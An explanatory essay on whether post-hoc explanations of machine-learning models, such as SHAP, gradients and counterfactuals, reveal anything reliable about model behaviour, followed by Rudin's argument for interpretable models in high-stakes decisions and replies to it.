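The experiments used ten networks trained on each of eight datasets and tested both questions for changes of up to 10% of a feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The image tests covered single pixels, which rarely matter alone, so the image result may not hold for larger regions.

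Querying the model to test the change in question is more reliable. For ten pixels under a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 queries would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, assuming a limit on how steeply the model's output can change. The same limit doesn't make SHAP or Integrated Gradients reliable, because the theorem holds even when every model in the class satisfies that limit.

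### When does an explanation rule anything out?

The theorem covers complete and linear methods, and questions about one feature or a group of features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026; revised November 2026) ask more generally in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* whether an explanation reveals anything about a model's behaviour on other inputs.

Günther and colleagues start with the set of all functions that the recipient considers possible. Learning the model's output for one input x0 removes every function with a different output there. Learning the explanation removes every remaining function that would have received a different explanation. They then draw a random sample of other inputs and list the outputs that the functions could produce on it. The explanation is informative if, with some positive probability, it shortens this list. An explanation that only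 repeats the prediction would be perfectly faithful but uninformative.

Suppose a curve has a value of 5 and a slope of 2 at x = 1, and the recipient wants to know its value at x = 1.1.

| What the recipient knows about the curve | Possible values without the slope at x = 1 | Possible values with it |
|---|---|---|
| It has a slope everywhere | Any | Any |
| The slope also stays between -10 and 10 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
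| The slope also changes by at most 4 per unit of x | 4 to 6 | 5.18 to 5.22 |

In the first two rows, the curve can follow the slope of 2 for a tiny distance and then turn, so knowing the slope excludes nothing. In the third row, the curve can't turn quickly. If β is the fastest rate at which the slope can change, then after a distance t the curve differs from its straight-line continuation by at most

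(β/2) · t²

Here that is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. The slope is less informative further away. At x = 2 the value could be anywhere from 5 to 9, compared with -5 to 15 if we didn't know the slope.

Günther and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any number of features. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even one with limited slopes, but become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slopes change. This qualifies Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that gradients are reliable for small enough changes. How small depends on the function and can't be determined from the gradient alone.

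SHAP is uninformative when the model can be any decision tree. The version that Günther and colleagues study, interventional SHAP, depends only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x0. A deep enough tree can put each sampled input that shares no feature value with x0 in its own tiny leaf, with any output, and still produce the same SHAP values. Limiting the tree's depth makes SHAP informative because the tree then has too few leaves to do this. A tree of depth 3, for instance, has at most eight leaves.

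The negative result applies even to additive models whose curves are deep trees. SHAP gives each curve's exact contribution at x0, but if a curve can jump anywhere, its value at x0 provides no information about its value at nearby points. People can understand additive models because they can see the whole curves.

Some explanations are informative no matter how complex the model is, because they guarantee something about a whole region of inputs. For example, a rule can guarantee that the model gives the same answer for every input the rule covers. The nearest input with a different answer also provides a guarantee, since all closer inputs must keep the original answer. In practice, search programs usually find a nearby input without proving that it is the nearest, and this weaker kind of counterfactual is uninformative for complex functions.

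"Uninformative" has a strict meaning here, which concerns what the recipient can rule out with certainty. A rule with a precision of 0.96 is surely useful to know, but it counts as uninformative over deep trees because any finite sample might fall within the 4% of cases where the rule fails. For the same reason, Günther and colleagues find that collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help. They leave arguments from probability to future research. They regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, since an informative explanation can still exclude very little.

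One practical remedy is to supply a guarantee with the explanation. If a provider can show that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of the input, the gradient becomes informative even to a recipient who otherwise knows only that the model's slopes are limited. For ReLU networks, such a guarantee can hold only between bends. Softplus networks have no sharp bends, but the provable limits on how fast a deep network's gradient changes may be too loose to be useful.

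The framework applies to tables of data, and Günther and colleagues have not extended it to text or language models. They accept that uninformative explanations can still help people explore data or debug code, where a wrong hint does little harm. People can deliberately manipulate explanations, but the negative results hold even when the provider is honest.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

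Günther and colleagues conjecture that a function allows useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a related practical argument that when decisions seriously affect people's lives, developers should build models that people can understand directly instead of explaining models that they can't. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes reviews of the field for often failing to distinguish these two activities.

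Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the recipient doesn't know which cases those are. It may also use different features from the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

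This premise applies to explanations that imitate the whole model, but not to narrower statements. "Removing x1 lowers the output from 2 to 0" omits most of what the small network does, but it is entirely true. The work of Günther and colleagues supports the weaker premise that a true statement about one input may justify no conclusion about any other.

The second premise is that even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The heatmaps show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

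Third, black boxes are hard to use safely even with an explanation. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to adjust for it without knowing by how much, and some may not realise that they need to. COMPAS also uses more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

The fourth premise is that interpretable models often lose no accuracy. On data from Broward County in Florida, a program called CORELS found three rules that predict arrests about as well as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin also argues more generally that limited data usually allow many models with nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection of them probably includes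 a simple one. This is an argument from plausibility, and Rudin accepts that finding the simple model can take a lot of computing and expert work.

Rudin derives two possible laws from these premises. The stronger would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

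### Replies to Rudin

Rudin's proposal does little for people who have to deal with a complex model already in use. No list of three rules can replace a language model, and auditors usually can't redesign the system they are investigating. Rudin also grants that explanations can reveal faults. For example, a network that read chest X-rays had learned to respond to the word "portable", which identified the type of machine. According to Rudin, an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this.

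Simpler models can also be less accurate. In *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), a small neural network accounted for 87% of the variation in medical insurance costs and linear regression for 78%. Linear regression is a very basic interpretable model, so a better one might have closed the gap. The experiment also partly supports Rudin, because a second linear model, trained to imitate the network, matched 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but accounted for only 67% of the variation in real costs. It is therefore better to fit a simple predictive model to the data than to a black box.

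The tests described earlier also found a trade-off between accuracy and explainability for images, though its size varied greatly. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables with meaningful columns, such as criminal records and credit histories, and the argument is strongest for that kind of data.

Built-in explanations can also fail. Concept scores can carry hidden information. In prototype networks, Rudin's main example for images, changes too small for people to see can alter what the network matches. People may also misuse a model they can read. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments from 2018 in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to notice and correct the models' mistakes.

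The stronger law would also be hard to enforce. Rudin says interpretability has no general definition because it depends on the field, so a company could always dispute whether a rival model counts as interpretable. The weaker law would leave more room for such disputes, but no ban would depend on them. Buyers would also see how much accuracy they gain, if any, by accepting a model they can't understand.
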